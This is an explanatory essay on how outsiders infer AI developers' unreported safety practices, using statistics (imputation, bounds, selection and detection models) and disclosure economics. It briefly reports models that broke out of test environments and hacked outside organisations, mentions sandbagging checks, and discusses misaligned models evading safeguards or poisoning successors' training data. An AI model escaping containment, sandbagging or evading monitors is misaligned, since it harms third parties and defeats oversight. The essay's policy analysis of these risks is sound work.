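# Inferring an AI developer's unobserved safety practices from what its peers report

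## What outsiders can see of an AI developer's safety practices

An AI developer's safety practices are the things it does to keep its models from causing serious harm. It may test a new model for dangerous abilities such as hacking, guard the model's files against theft, restrict which employees can use the model, and monitor what the model does when they use it. Nearly all of this happens out of public view. Regulators, researchers who grade AI companies, and rival developers often need to know whether a particular company follows a particular practice, but often they cannot check directly. They then look at what comparable companies report and infer that this company is probably similar.

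A *reporting developer* is one that has reported on a given safety practice by answering a survey about it, publishing the information or filing it with a regulator. A *silent developer* is one that has not reported on the practice, for whatever reason. A company can be both, since it may report on one practice and not another.

### What a developer promises, reports and does

One safety practice is testing a model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it widely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test just before the public launch may come too late, because thieves can steal a powerful model and employees can misuse it before its release. Developers now also use their newest models to write code and do AI research. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier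 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that if such a model were misaligned or compromised, it could distort safety research or poison the training data of its successors.

Developers usually publish their safety commitments in a policy. METR (2025) compared a number of these policies on four components: thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, security for the model's files, measures against misuse, and conditions for halting deployment. The commitments are mostly conditional, and a company can rewrite them. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades leading AI companies twice a year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger line.

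A developer's report is its own account of what it has done. For the 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside testers had finished their safety tests before or after "broad internal deployment", meaning that many teams in the company have access for normal use. OpenAI answered "after", as it had for the previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025). At least one other company answered "before".

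Neither answer contains much about the dates, people and test results that make up a developer's actual practice. "Before" is true whether the testers had six weeks or an afternoon. Other sources sometimes give a little more detail. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) cites Anthropic's published account of a 24-hour review of its model Claude Mythos Preview before internal deployment, which included checks for sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test). An outsider can learn from this how long the review took and one thing it checked for, but not whether 24 hours was long enough. A review by a company's own staff also would not answer the institute's question, which was about outside testers.

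Some AI developers acknowledge that they have not fully implemented their published safety frameworks. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how much of their frameworks they had put into effect, Google DeepMind said all of it, Anthropic and Meta said most, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. By OpenAI's own account, then, its framework does not yet fully describe what it does. These answers are also self-reports, so an outsider who assumes that Google DeepMind follows its whole framework is relying on the company's word.

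### How outsiders learn of a practice

*Public documents* are the main source. They include policies, research papers, and the "system cards" or "model cards" that developers publish with a new model. The developer chooses what goes in them. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the model card summary had not mentioned them. The changes may well have been trivial, but someone who read only the card would not have known about them. There are good reasons for some omissions. Charnock and colleagues note that details of safeguards can help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them, and that figures on computing power can reveal a new training run to competitors. Companies also have an incentive not to admit to light human oversight, because doing so invites scrutiny.

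*Surveys* give every company the same questions, so the answers are easier to compare than documents each company writes in its own way. But some companies do not reply, and the answers are hard to check. In 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that external testers had finished before broad internal deployment, but it did not name the testers, so outsiders could not ask them. In 2026 xAI did not return the survey.

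*Confidential reports* go to a regulator or a trusted third party, with legal or contractual protection from publication. They can include details that a company would keep out of a public document. Charnock and colleagues propose giving high-level summaries to the public and sensitive material to regulators and auditors. Laws in California, New York and the EU already require some confidential reporting. Everyone except the recipient still sees little or nothing, and the recipient sees what the developer chose to write. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories complain that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act rest on companies' own declarations. They want officials to be able to verify such things as evaluation results and how much computing power a company has used.

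*Inspection*, in which an outsider examines a developer's practices directly, can reveal things that even an honest report would omit because the developer does not know them. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But inspections can be incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes pilot reviews of how Anthropic and OpenAI use AI internally and concludes that such reviews are feasible and valuable, though the pilots did not cover every safety-critical use. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, raises a different difficulty. Developers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule compels them to disclose these as decisions. Inspectors will miss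 these decisions if they read only the test results, but have a better chance of finding them if they can question the staff.

*Incidents* reveal safety practices that have failed. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of its kind. Within days Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). An incident is strong evidence that a control failed at a particular time, but weak evidence about other developers, because a developer with no known incidents may have better controls, may have been lucky, or may not have noticed.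 Outsiders also lacked details about OpenAI and Anthropic themselves. According to Uuk, the European Commission was still asking the two companies in November how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response.

*Whistleblowers* and the journalists they talk to can reveal what a company would rather keep quiet. The EU opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in the summer of 2026. But an employee usually knows only one part of the company, and whether they come forward depends on the personal consequences. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked it down because Meta enforces a non-disparagement agreement. Outsiders can infer very little from an absence of complaints at such a company.

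Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) examined these information gaps in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach that supplements what companies publish with third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

### Why direct access is scarce

The EU has given a public body more authority to inspect AI developers than most jurisdictions have. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power, through its AI Office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations, request access to the models, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Stan reported that the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff that week.

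Other counts differ somewhat. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the AI safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together. By any of these counts, the office has few staff per company. Spread evenly over the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, 36 people come to four per company, and the AI Office has more than nine companies to watch.

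More staff are coming. McNeil wrote of 38 additional people, and Politis expected about 40 posts to become available during 2027. If these are the same posts, few of the new staff can have been at work when the powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose AI by 2030.

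Staffing is only one limit on the EU AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which left it unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the Hugging Face break-in. Testing a model before staff use it widely also happens before release, so the office's authority may be least clear on the practice outsiders know least about. The office's first formal step, on 24 August, was to collect reports by sending developers written requests for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would be closer to inspection. Private evaluators have no such powers and get access only when a developer allows it.

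### The inference in four steps

In statistics, *imputation* means filling in a missing value with an estimate drawn from other cases. An evaluator might apply it to AI developers when, for example, a small developer has not reported whether it tests its models before staff use them widely.

1. The evaluator chooses a *peer group*, the set of comparable firms whose reports will serve as evidence. Say there are eight.
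2. The evaluator collects their reports. Five of the eight report testing first, or 62.5%.
3. The evaluator adjusts for known differences. Four of the eight are large companies, and all four test first. Of the four small ones, only one does.
4. The evaluator assigns the result to the silent developer. It is small, so the estimate is one in four, and the entry in the evaluator's table becomes "probably not".

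The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the evaluator's choices. Without the third step, the entry would have been "probably yes". If the evaluator had grouped firms by country instead of size, the entry might have been different again. The final estimate is based on four small companies, one of which happened to test first.

Real evaluators do something similar, though less explicitly. The Future of Life Institute chooses companies by the standing of their models, their continued investment and their region. It also briefs its reviewers on Chinese regulation so that they do not interpret Chinese companies' evidence using American and European assumptions, which is a form of the third step. In its index, the institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, none of which has published a safety framework, largely reflect the Chinese regulatory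 environment. The reviewers used a fact about the group in place of a missing fact about each firm, although that fact was a shared legal setting rather than peers' survey answers.

Regulators face the same problem when they decide whom to examine. An office with four people per company has to choose which company to examine first. If most comparable developers report testing before internal use, one official might infer that a silent developer also tests and can be examined later, while a more suspicious official would treat the silence as a reason to examine it first.

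Developers also judge one another's safety practices and act on those judgments. Some companies weakened their pledges to pause by making them depend on what competitors do, and a company cannot apply such a condition without some belief about its competitors' practices. But Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer may also improve its internal practices when rivals publicly demonstrate more responsible ones.

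### Three questions about the result

A firm that does not report its safety practices may differ from the peers that do. An evaluator can adjust for differences in size or country because outsiders can see them. But two firms of the same size in the same country may still differ in how much their managers care about safety or how rushed the last release was, and the evaluator cannot adjust for these differences if nobody has recorded them.

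A developer may say little about its safety practices because it fears helping attackers or rivals, lacks the staff to fill in questionnaires, or has nothing good to report. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing fast and much remained uncertain. That could be true, but a company with a thin plan might write the same thing. The institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and any estimate of a silent firm's practices depends heavily on which of the two explains the silence.

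Inferring a developer's practices from its peers' reports depends on whether those reports are true and whether they are independent of one another. The institute cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Independence is easier to overlook. Several developers wrote their safety policies in response to the same commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and each could read the policies published before its own. If eight companies describe the same practice in similar words, they may have each decided on it separately, or seven may have copied the first.

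## Statistical theory: what peers' reports say about a silent firm

Suppose an evaluator asks nine comparable AI developers whether they test new models for dangerous capabilities before staff use them widely. Four say they do, one says it does not, and the other four stay silent. The evaluator wants to know what share of the nine does this testing, and whether one particular silent developer does.

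Among the reporting developers, the share is 4/5, or 0.8. Most of the methods below come from survey statisticians and medical researchers, who routinely deal with missing answers like these. They usually have hundreds or thousands of cases, though, and some of their methods work badly with nine. We assume for now that the five answers are true.

### Classes of missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused some values to be missing. Statisticians now usually distinguish three classes of missing data. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, define them for trials in which some patients' outcomes are unknown, and they carry over to AI developers with little change:

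- *Missing completely at random*: silence has nothing to do with any characteristic of the developer. Perhaps the questionnaire went astray at four firms, and it could as easily have been any other four.
- *Missing at random*: once the evaluator accounts for known characteristics, silence is unrelated to the hidden value. Small developers may answer less often because they have fewer people to fill in forms. The condition still holds if, among small developers, those with the practice and those without it are equally likely to answer, and the same is true among large ones.
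- *Missing not at random*, or "informatively missing": silence is related to the hidden value even among developers whose known characteristics are the same. The obvious case is *selective silence*, which depends on the hidden value itself, as when firms with weak practices do not answer. But nobody has to be hiding anything. A disorganised company may neither test its models nor answer its post.

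"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because silence can still follow a strong pattern as long as the evaluator has recorded whatever explains it. If this assumption and some technical conditions hold, an analyst can work from the reported values and ignore how the gaps arose. The same analysis is usually biased if the data are not missing at random.

The evaluator cannot tell from the answers which class applies. There are four yeses, one no and four gaps whether the four silent developers lost the questionnaire or all declined because they do not test. This is why Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, calls missing at random an "untestable" assumption. Evidence about it has to come from outside the answers, such as from a later inspection or a company's stated reason for not answering.

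### Ways of filling the gaps

To see how the common imputation methods differ, suppose the evaluator also knows each developer's size. Three of the five reporting developers are large, and all three have the practice. The other two are small, and one of them has it. Of the four silent developers, one is large and three are small.

The simplest method is the *peer average*. The evaluator assigns every silent developer the reporters' share, 0.8, so the estimate for all nine is also 0.8. This assumes that silent developers have the practice as often as reporting ones do, and it doesn't adjust for most of the silent ones being small.

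In *nearest-match* imputation, the evaluator copies the answer of the reporting developer that most resembles the silent one. The US Census Bureau fills most missing answers in its American Housing Survey this way, using those of a similar household. Manski quotes with some admiration the bureau's admission that it does not know how close the copied values are to the real ones. The method assumes that the characteristics used for matching are the relevant ones, and that matched firms do not differ in some unrecorded way that made one of them silent. With few reporters, the estimate can also change greatly depending on whose answer is copied. The estimated share of the nine developers with the practice is 8/9 if all three small silent developers most resemble the small reporter that has it, but 5/9 if they most resemble the other small reporter.

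With *regression*, the evaluator fits an equation that predicts the practice from known characteristics, then applies it to the silent developers. If size is the only characteristic, the prediction is 1 for the large silent developer and 0.5 for each small one, which gives an estimate of 0.72 for all nine developers. The evaluator assumes that the equation includes the right characteristics in the right form, and that it holds for silent firms as well as reporting ones. Five answers are too few to add country, age and funding, because a linear equation with a constant and four predictors can generally fit any five answers perfectly, which leaves no errors by which to judge it.

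A *hierarchical model* treats the groups as different but related. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall share, and pulls harder when the group has few reports. One simple version adds imaginary firms to each group that have the practice at the overall rate. With four imaginary firms per group, the estimate for small developers becomes (1 + 4 × 0.8) / (2 + 4), or 0.70, and the estimate for large ones becomes (3 + 4 × 0.8) / (3 + 4), or 0.89. The estimated share for all nine developers is then 0.78. This is more sensible than being certain that the large silent developer has the practice because three others do. The assumption is that the groups' true rates come from a common distribution, and the number of imaginary firms should reflect how much those rates differ. Modellers usually estimate that difference from the data, but two groups provide almost no information about it.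 A silent developer has no report of its own, so its estimate is simply that of its group.

The four methods give estimates for the nine developers ranging from 0.56 to 0.89, and all of them rely on some version of the missing-at-random assumption. *Misguided Use of Observed Covariates to Impute Missing Covariates in Conditional Prediction* (2021) states that imputing from observable data provides no new information beyond those data. Higgins and colleagues warn that filling in individual cases and then analysing the completed table makes the data set seem larger than it is. Five independent reports with a share of 0.8 have a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of about 0.18. If the evaluator fills the four gaps at the same rate and counts nine firms, the standard error falls to 0.13, even though the evaluator has no new data.

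Rubin later promoted *multiple imputation* to deal with this. The analyst fills each gap many times with random draws from a model of the missing values, and the spread of the results reflects some of the uncertainty. Manski objects that the draws are only as good as the model. Making more of them shows more precisely what the model implies, but doesn't correct its assumptions. Rubin accepted that whoever builds the data set has to model the missing values correctly, but Manski sees no evidence that they can. Manski also points out that using an estimated average directly is simpler and more precise, so an evaluator with a credible estimate of the rate among silent firms doesn't need random draws.

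### A group's average and a single firm

Estimating a group's average is easier than predicting one firm. Suppose silence is random, and 400 of the 500 developers that report have the practice. The standard error of the estimated share is then about 0.018. But if the evaluator guesses "yes" for each silent developer, about one guess in five will be wrong, and another 500 reports would not lower that error rate. Mistakes about individual firms partly cancel in an average, but nothing offsets a wrong guess that leads a regulator to skip an inspection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, deals only with averages and leaves individual predictions, "the harder problem", to a sequel.

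To predict individual firms better, the evaluator needs characteristics that distinguish firms with the practice from firms without it. In the example, firm size distinguishes them slightly.

### Bounds

The evaluator can also assume nothing about the missing cases and compute *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. The share of developers with the practice is at least 4/9 (0.44), if none of the four silent developers has it, and at most 8/9 (0.89), if all four do.

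Manski has developed this approach since the late 1980s. Where *f* is the share of firms that report and *p* is the share of reporters with the practice, the bounds are:

lowest share = *f* × *p*

highest share = *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*)

The gap between the bounds is 1 − *f*, the share of firms that are silent. Adding firms to the group narrows this gap only if a larger proportion report. If 500 of 900 developers reported and 400 of them had the practice, the bounds would still be 4/9 and 8/9. In the group of nine, each additional report narrows the gap by 1/9.

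Without some assumption that connects silent developers to reporting ones, the other firms' answers imply nothing about a single silent developer, so the bounds on its chance of having the practice are 0 and 1. Horowitz and Manski (1995) note that nonresponse usually rules out an exact estimate of a group's statistics unless the analyst makes untestable assumptions, but still allows bounds on those statistics.

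An evaluator who must give a single estimate without making assumptions can use the midpoint, 6/9, which is off by at most 2/9, or 0.22. The reporters' share, 0.8, could be off by as much as 0.36. Manski notes that in large samples no other choice has a smaller worst-case squared bias than the midpoint.

Many analysts dislike bounds because they are often too wide to settle anything. These bounds allow both that most of the nine developers lack the practice and that nearly all have it. Manski's answer is to add only assumptions that the analyst finds credible. Suppose the evaluator assumes that silent developers have the practice no more often than reporting ones do. Four of the five reporting developers have it, so at most three of the four silent ones can, and the upper bound falls from 8/9 to 7/9. The gain is modest, but many people who disagree about the silent developers could accept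 the assumption.

### From bounds to a probability

To get a probability for one silent developer, the evaluator has to assume more. A standard Bayesian calculation starts with a *uniform prior*, meaning that before seeing any reports the evaluator considers every possible underlying rate, from 0 to 1, equally likely. It also treats the firms as *exchangeable*, so that swapping their names would not change any of the probabilities. The chance that a silent developer has the practice is then:

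(4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 0.71

The prior has the same effect as adding two firms, one with the practice and one without. It pulls the estimate below 0.8 because there are only five reports.

Exchangeability is the stronger of these assumptions. It treats silent and reporting developers as interchangeable, so a developer's silence is uninformative. Under the same assumptions, the chance that all four silent developers have the practice is 1/3, and the chance that none of them does is 1/42. But the five reports do not rule out that none of the silent developers has it. An evaluator who considers that outcome realistic does not believe the firms are exchangeable and should not use 5/7.

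### Sensitivity analysis

Higgins and colleagues recommend varying the assumption about the missing cases to see how much the result changes. They express this assumption as an odds ratio between missing and observed cases. The odds of having a practice are the probability of having it divided by the probability of lacking it, so the reporting developers' odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a silent developer's odds are a tenth of that, or 0.4, its probability of having the practice is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29.

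| Silent developers' odds, relative to reporters' | Chance that a silent developer has the practice | Expected share of all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Equal (missing at random) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Half | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A quarter | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A tenth | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.44 |

The chance that a single silent developer follows the practice changes much more than the share of the group that does, because the evaluator already knows about five of the nine developers. If a silent developer's odds are a quarter of the reporters' odds, its chance falls from "probably yes" to about 50%.

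An odds ratio works in both directions, so a ratio of a tenth also means that firms with the practice have ten times the odds of reporting. In the row for a tenth, about 78% of the developers with the practice have reported, compared with about 26% of those without it. Although a tenth may sound extreme, plenty of people would find that gap believable when an honest answer might embarrass the company.

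Higgins and colleagues also suggest that researchers use the reasons for missing data when they know them. They might assume that a patient who moved away did as well as the patients who stayed, but that the treatment failed for a patient who left because they were getting worse. Researchers who study ways to quit smoking commonly assume that everyone who drops out still smokes. Similarly, an evaluator might put a developer near "equal" if its parent company refuses all questionnaires, but much lower if the developer answered every question except this one. These choices are subjective, and the evaluator should publish them.

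Sometimes the assumptions don't matter. Higgins and colleagues tried a range of them on trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, and the overall conclusion held. For the nine developers, the conclusion that most of the group has the practice holds even if a silent developer's odds of having it are only a tenth of a reporting developer's. A conclusion about a single silent developer does not hold across that range.

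### Meng's identity

Meng found an exact expression for the error that an evaluator makes by using the reporters' average for the whole group:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across all the firms, between reporting and having the practice. As before, *f* is the share of firms that report. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the practice varies across the firms. For a yes-or-no practice with a true share *t*, it equals √(*t*(1 − *t*)).

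If all four silent developers lack the practice, the true share is 4/9 and σ is about 0.50. Five of nine developers report, so the middle term is √(4/5), or about 0.89. The correlation is 0.8. Multiplying the three gives an error of 0.36, which equals the reported share, 0.80, minus the true share, 0.44.

The evaluator cannot calculate ρ from the survey, since that would require the missing answers, but the identity shows how large an error a given correlation would cause. In the main example, the 2016 US presidential election, Meng used a large survey to estimate that the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would estimate Trump's share of the vote no better than a true random sample of about 400. For a given correlation and a given share reporting, the error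 is the same size in a large population as in a small one. The usual margin of error, however, shrinks as the number of answers grows, so analysts with a lot of data can be very confident in an estimate that is quite wrong.

With only nine developers, an evaluator can be misled by chance as well as by selective silence. Even if a lottery decides which firms report, ρ is rarely exactly zero. Its typical size is about 1/√(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of firms, which is 0.35 for nine firms. If the true share were 4/9, random silence alone would typically produce an error of about 0.16.

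On the other hand, a nearly full set of answers is much easier to get from nine companies than from a country. A 99% sample has almost no error, but in practice even a small bias is very hard to overcome in large samples that fall short of that. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post that discusses Meng's result, describes the temptation to think that anything approaching 99% must be nearly as good. An evaluator who persuades three of the four silent developers to answer has answers from eight of the nine, and the last one can change the share by no more than 1/9.

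### Overclaiming

Meng's identity holds only if the reported values are true. Suppose instead that every developer with the practice says so, but that half of those without it claim to have it. If the true share among the reporting developers is *t*, the share that claims the practice is:

*t* + 0.5 × (1 − *t*)

If four of five reporting developers say they have a practice, and half of those that lack it falsely claim it, the true share *t* is 0.6. Three developers have the practice, one lacks it and admits this, and one lacks it but claims to have it. More generally, if a share *c* of the developers without the practice claim to have it, then *t* = (reported share − *c*) / (1 − *c*). At *c* = 0.8 the result is zero, so a reported share of 0.8 is possible even if none of the developers has the practice. The evaluator cannot learn *c* from the claims themselves and needs to check at least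 some of them.

Overclaiming by reporters also inflates the estimates for silent developers. If the true share of reporters with the practice is 0.6, the bounds for the group of nine become 3/9 and 7/9, and the reporters' odds fall from 4 to 1.5. If a silent developer's odds are a tenth of the reporters', its chance of having the practice is about 0.13, down from 0.29 before the correction. The evaluator should correct for false claims before adjusting for silence, because the adjustment multiplies the reporters' odds.

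### How many independent reports there are

Reports may also be true and yet provide less evidence than their number suggests, because firms copy one another or respond to the same pressures. If every pair of reports has a correlation of *r*, the *effective sample size* of *n* reports is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five reports with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. The standard error of the average rises from 0.18 to 0.31. As a rough adjustment, the evaluator can use 1.7 reports in the Bayesian calculation, keeping 80% of them positive, which lowers the chance for a silent developer from 0.71 to about 0.64. Collecting more reports of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even a thousand carry slightly less information than two independent ones.

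The discount applies when the evaluator uses the five reports to estimate how developers of this kind generally behave. It does not change the bounds for the nine, since four true yeses still mean that four developers have the practice. The source of the correlation also matters. If a law pushed all five reporting developers towards the practice and also binds the silent one, their agreement is good evidence about it, but if they took their answers from a shared template, the agreement mostly reflects the template. The formula gives the same discount in both cases, so the evaluator has to find out which one applies.

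### Heckman's selection correction

The methods so far either assume that silence is uninformative or ask the evaluator to choose how informative it is. The economist James Heckman devised a way to estimate this from the data. His *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) treats selection bias as a mistake in the analyst's equation that a simple extra step can correct.

The analyst writes two equations, one for whether a firm reports and one for whether it has the practice. Each includes an error term for everything the analyst has not recorded. If the error terms are correlated, firms that are unexpectedly willing to report are also unexpectedly likely (or unlikely) to have the practice, so a firm's silence is evidence about whether it has the practice. In Heckman's two-step version, the analyst uses the reporting equation to estimate each reporting firm's expected error term,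 then adds this estimate to the practice equation as an extra variable. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts often fit both equations together.

For the correction to work well, something has to affect whether a firm reports without affecting whether it has the practice. Imagine 200 developers and a lottery that sends half of them a single email and gives the other half persistent phone calls. In the email group, 50 developers answer, and 40 of those have the practice. In the call group, 80 answer, and 52 of those have it. The calls therefore add 30 answers, 12 of them from developers with the practice, so developers that answer only when called have it about 40% of the time, compared with 80% for those that would answer an email. The lottery makes the two groups comparable, so the difference must come from who answers. The analyst has to extrapolate for the 20 in each hundred that would not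 answer even after the calls, usually by assuming that the error terms follow a bell-shaped distribution.

Researchers have done something very similar with HIV surveys, in which people who suspect they are infected may refuse a blood test. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2015) corrects for these refusals by using the identity of the interviewer. Some interviewers are better at persuading people to take the test, but after accounting for region, sex and language, there is little reason to expect them to meet more people with HIV. An earlier analysis applied this idea to men who refused the test in a 2007 survey in Zambia. The estimated share of these men with HIV was 12% under ordinary imputation and 53% under the selection model, which used interviewer identity.

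That is a very large difference, but McGovern and colleagues think the higher figure is plausible, because studies that follow people over time have also found that refusers are more likely to be infected. Such corrections are still uncertain, even with their improved method. Using it, they estimated that 16.3% of all Zambian men in the survey's age range had HIV, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.0% to 18.4%. That interval includes the uncorrected figure of 12.1%, the rate among men who took the test. In Ghana they found little sign of selection bias. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates* compared several methods on data from 142,706 people in seven African countries, and the selection models differed from the standard corrections by up to 5% in Lesotho, without much loss of precision.

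Nine developers are far too few for this. A lottery would put four in one group and five in the other, and a single answer could reverse the result. McGovern and colleagues report that even in national surveys, the older versions of the model sometimes fail to produce an estimate, or produce an absurd one in which everybody who refused has HIV or nobody does. Analysts commonly pooled all interviewers with fewer than 50 interviews because they could not estimate each one's effect separately, and few evaluators of AI developers will have 50 companies in total.

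It would also be hard to find a variable that affects whether a developer reports but not its safety practices. Size affects whether a developer has someone to answer questionnaires, but it also affects whether it has a testing team. A survey that arrives in the week of a big release may go unanswered, but companies with frequent rushed releases may also test less. Without a suitable variable, the correction term tends to overlap heavily with the other variables in the equation. Puhani (1997), in *Foul or Fair?*, surveyed simulation studies and concluded that in this situation a plain regression on the reporting cases is the most robust of the simple options, even though it doesn't correct for selection. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of how criminologists use Heckman's method, found important errors in the vast majority of studies it examined and adds that even a correct application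 can greatly inflate the standard errors. An evaluator could still create a suitable variable by randomising the follow-up to a survey, which costs little, and pool the results over several years.

### Detection-controlled estimation

Inspections can also miss violations, so a clean report doesn't prove that a firm complied. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method for separating how often firms break rules from how often inspectors notice. *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) gave the method its name.

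This method also uses two equations, one for whether a violation occurs and one for whether the inspector detects it. The records contain only detected violations. If firms break a rule with probability *V* and inspectors detect a violation with probability *D*, the share of inspections with a recorded violation is *V* × *D*. A recorded rate of 20% could mean that 20% of firms break the rule and inspectors catch them all, or that 40% do and inspectors catch half. Likewise, in the overclaiming example, two of the five reporting developers lacked the practice and the evaluator learned of only one, so asking the companies corresponds to a *D* of 50%.

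To separate *V* from *D*, the analyst needs something that affects one and not the other, which differences between inspectors can provide. Suppose two inspectors visit similar firms, and one records violations at 30% of them and the other at 15%. If neither invents violations, the true rate is at least 30% and the less observant inspector misses at least half of them. These figures don't show how many violations both inspectors miss. The analyst has to estimate that using further variables and assumptions about the mathematical form of the equations.

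Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, applied the approach to more than a thousand inspections by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The models estimate how often violations occur at each plant while allowing for inspectors who miss them. They also allow violations to persist between inspections, which helps because a long-standing problem found by one inspector in June must have been missed by another in March. Feinstein used the models to rank plants by their tendency to violate the rules, whereas a ranking based on the raw records would have penalised plants with observant inspectors. The study also used them to measure how much detection rates varied among inspectors and to examine whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants.

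In *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, Feinstein (1991) later applied a version of the method to US tax audits, where an examiner may find only part of the income someone has hidden. Feinstein estimated that the average examiner detected about half of all evasion. Differences among examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences among taxpayers did. Feinstein urged caution about the absolute detection rates because it is hard to establish statistically how much evasion every examiner misses.

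The method also depends on how an agency assigns its inspectors. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that less experienced inspectors disproportionately go to US nuclear plants far from the regulator's regional offices. An analyst who ignored this could conclude that remote plants are safer when their inspectors are only missing more problems. They also found that doubling an inspector's experience raises the plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but it suggests that experienced inspectors change how a plant operates as well as what gets recorded.

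AI regulators do not yet have the records for this kind of analysis. It requires several inspectors to carry out many inspections of comparable firms, and so far outsiders have completed only a handful of reviews at a few developers. Regulators could make the analysis possible by rotating inspectors among companies, preferably at random, and recording who examined what, including inspections that found nothing.

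## Incentive theory: why some firms stay silent and others report alike

The calculations in the last section treated each developer's silence as fixed. But developers choose whether to report, and they can see how evaluators treat those that don't. An evaluator's rule for inferring unreported practices can therefore change how many practices go unreported, and by which developers.

Economists have studied choices about what to disclose since about 1980, mostly by imagining a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer does. The reasoning also applies to a company reporting to its regulator, an example Milgrom (1981) gives in *Good News and Bad News* alongside the salesman and the customer.

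### Unravelling

In a simple example, nine developers test their models with different degrees of thoroughness, scored from 1 to 9, with one developer at each score. "Developer 7" is the one whose true score is 7. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it without effort or expense. It cannot lie, and it wants the evaluator to rate it as highly as possible. The evaluator knows that there is one developer at each score, but not which is which, and gives every silent developer the average score of the silent group. A developer changes what it does only if that would raise its rating.

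If nobody reports, everyone gets a 5. Developers 6 to 9 can do better by proving their scores, so they report. The average of those left falls to 3, and developers 4 and 5 report too. It falls to 2 and developer 3 reports, then to 1.5 and developer 2 reports. Only developer 1 is still silent, and it gets a 1 whether it reports or not. Economists call this *unravelling*. Firms disclose one after another because observers take silence as bad news.

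Milgrom's proof reaches the same result without going through the rounds. A developer can always prove its score, so it never has to accept a lower one. The nine true scores add up to 45, and an evaluator whose beliefs are right on average cannot assign scores that total more than 45. Since no developer gets less than its true score, each must get exactly its true score. Milgrom calls the evaluator's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the evaluator assumes that whatever a developer withholds is as bad as it could be.

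*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that can hold up to 100. If the seller labels the box "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. An evaluator could read a vague safety report in the same way. If a developer writes that it tests for "at least one" dangerous capability, it probably tests for only one.

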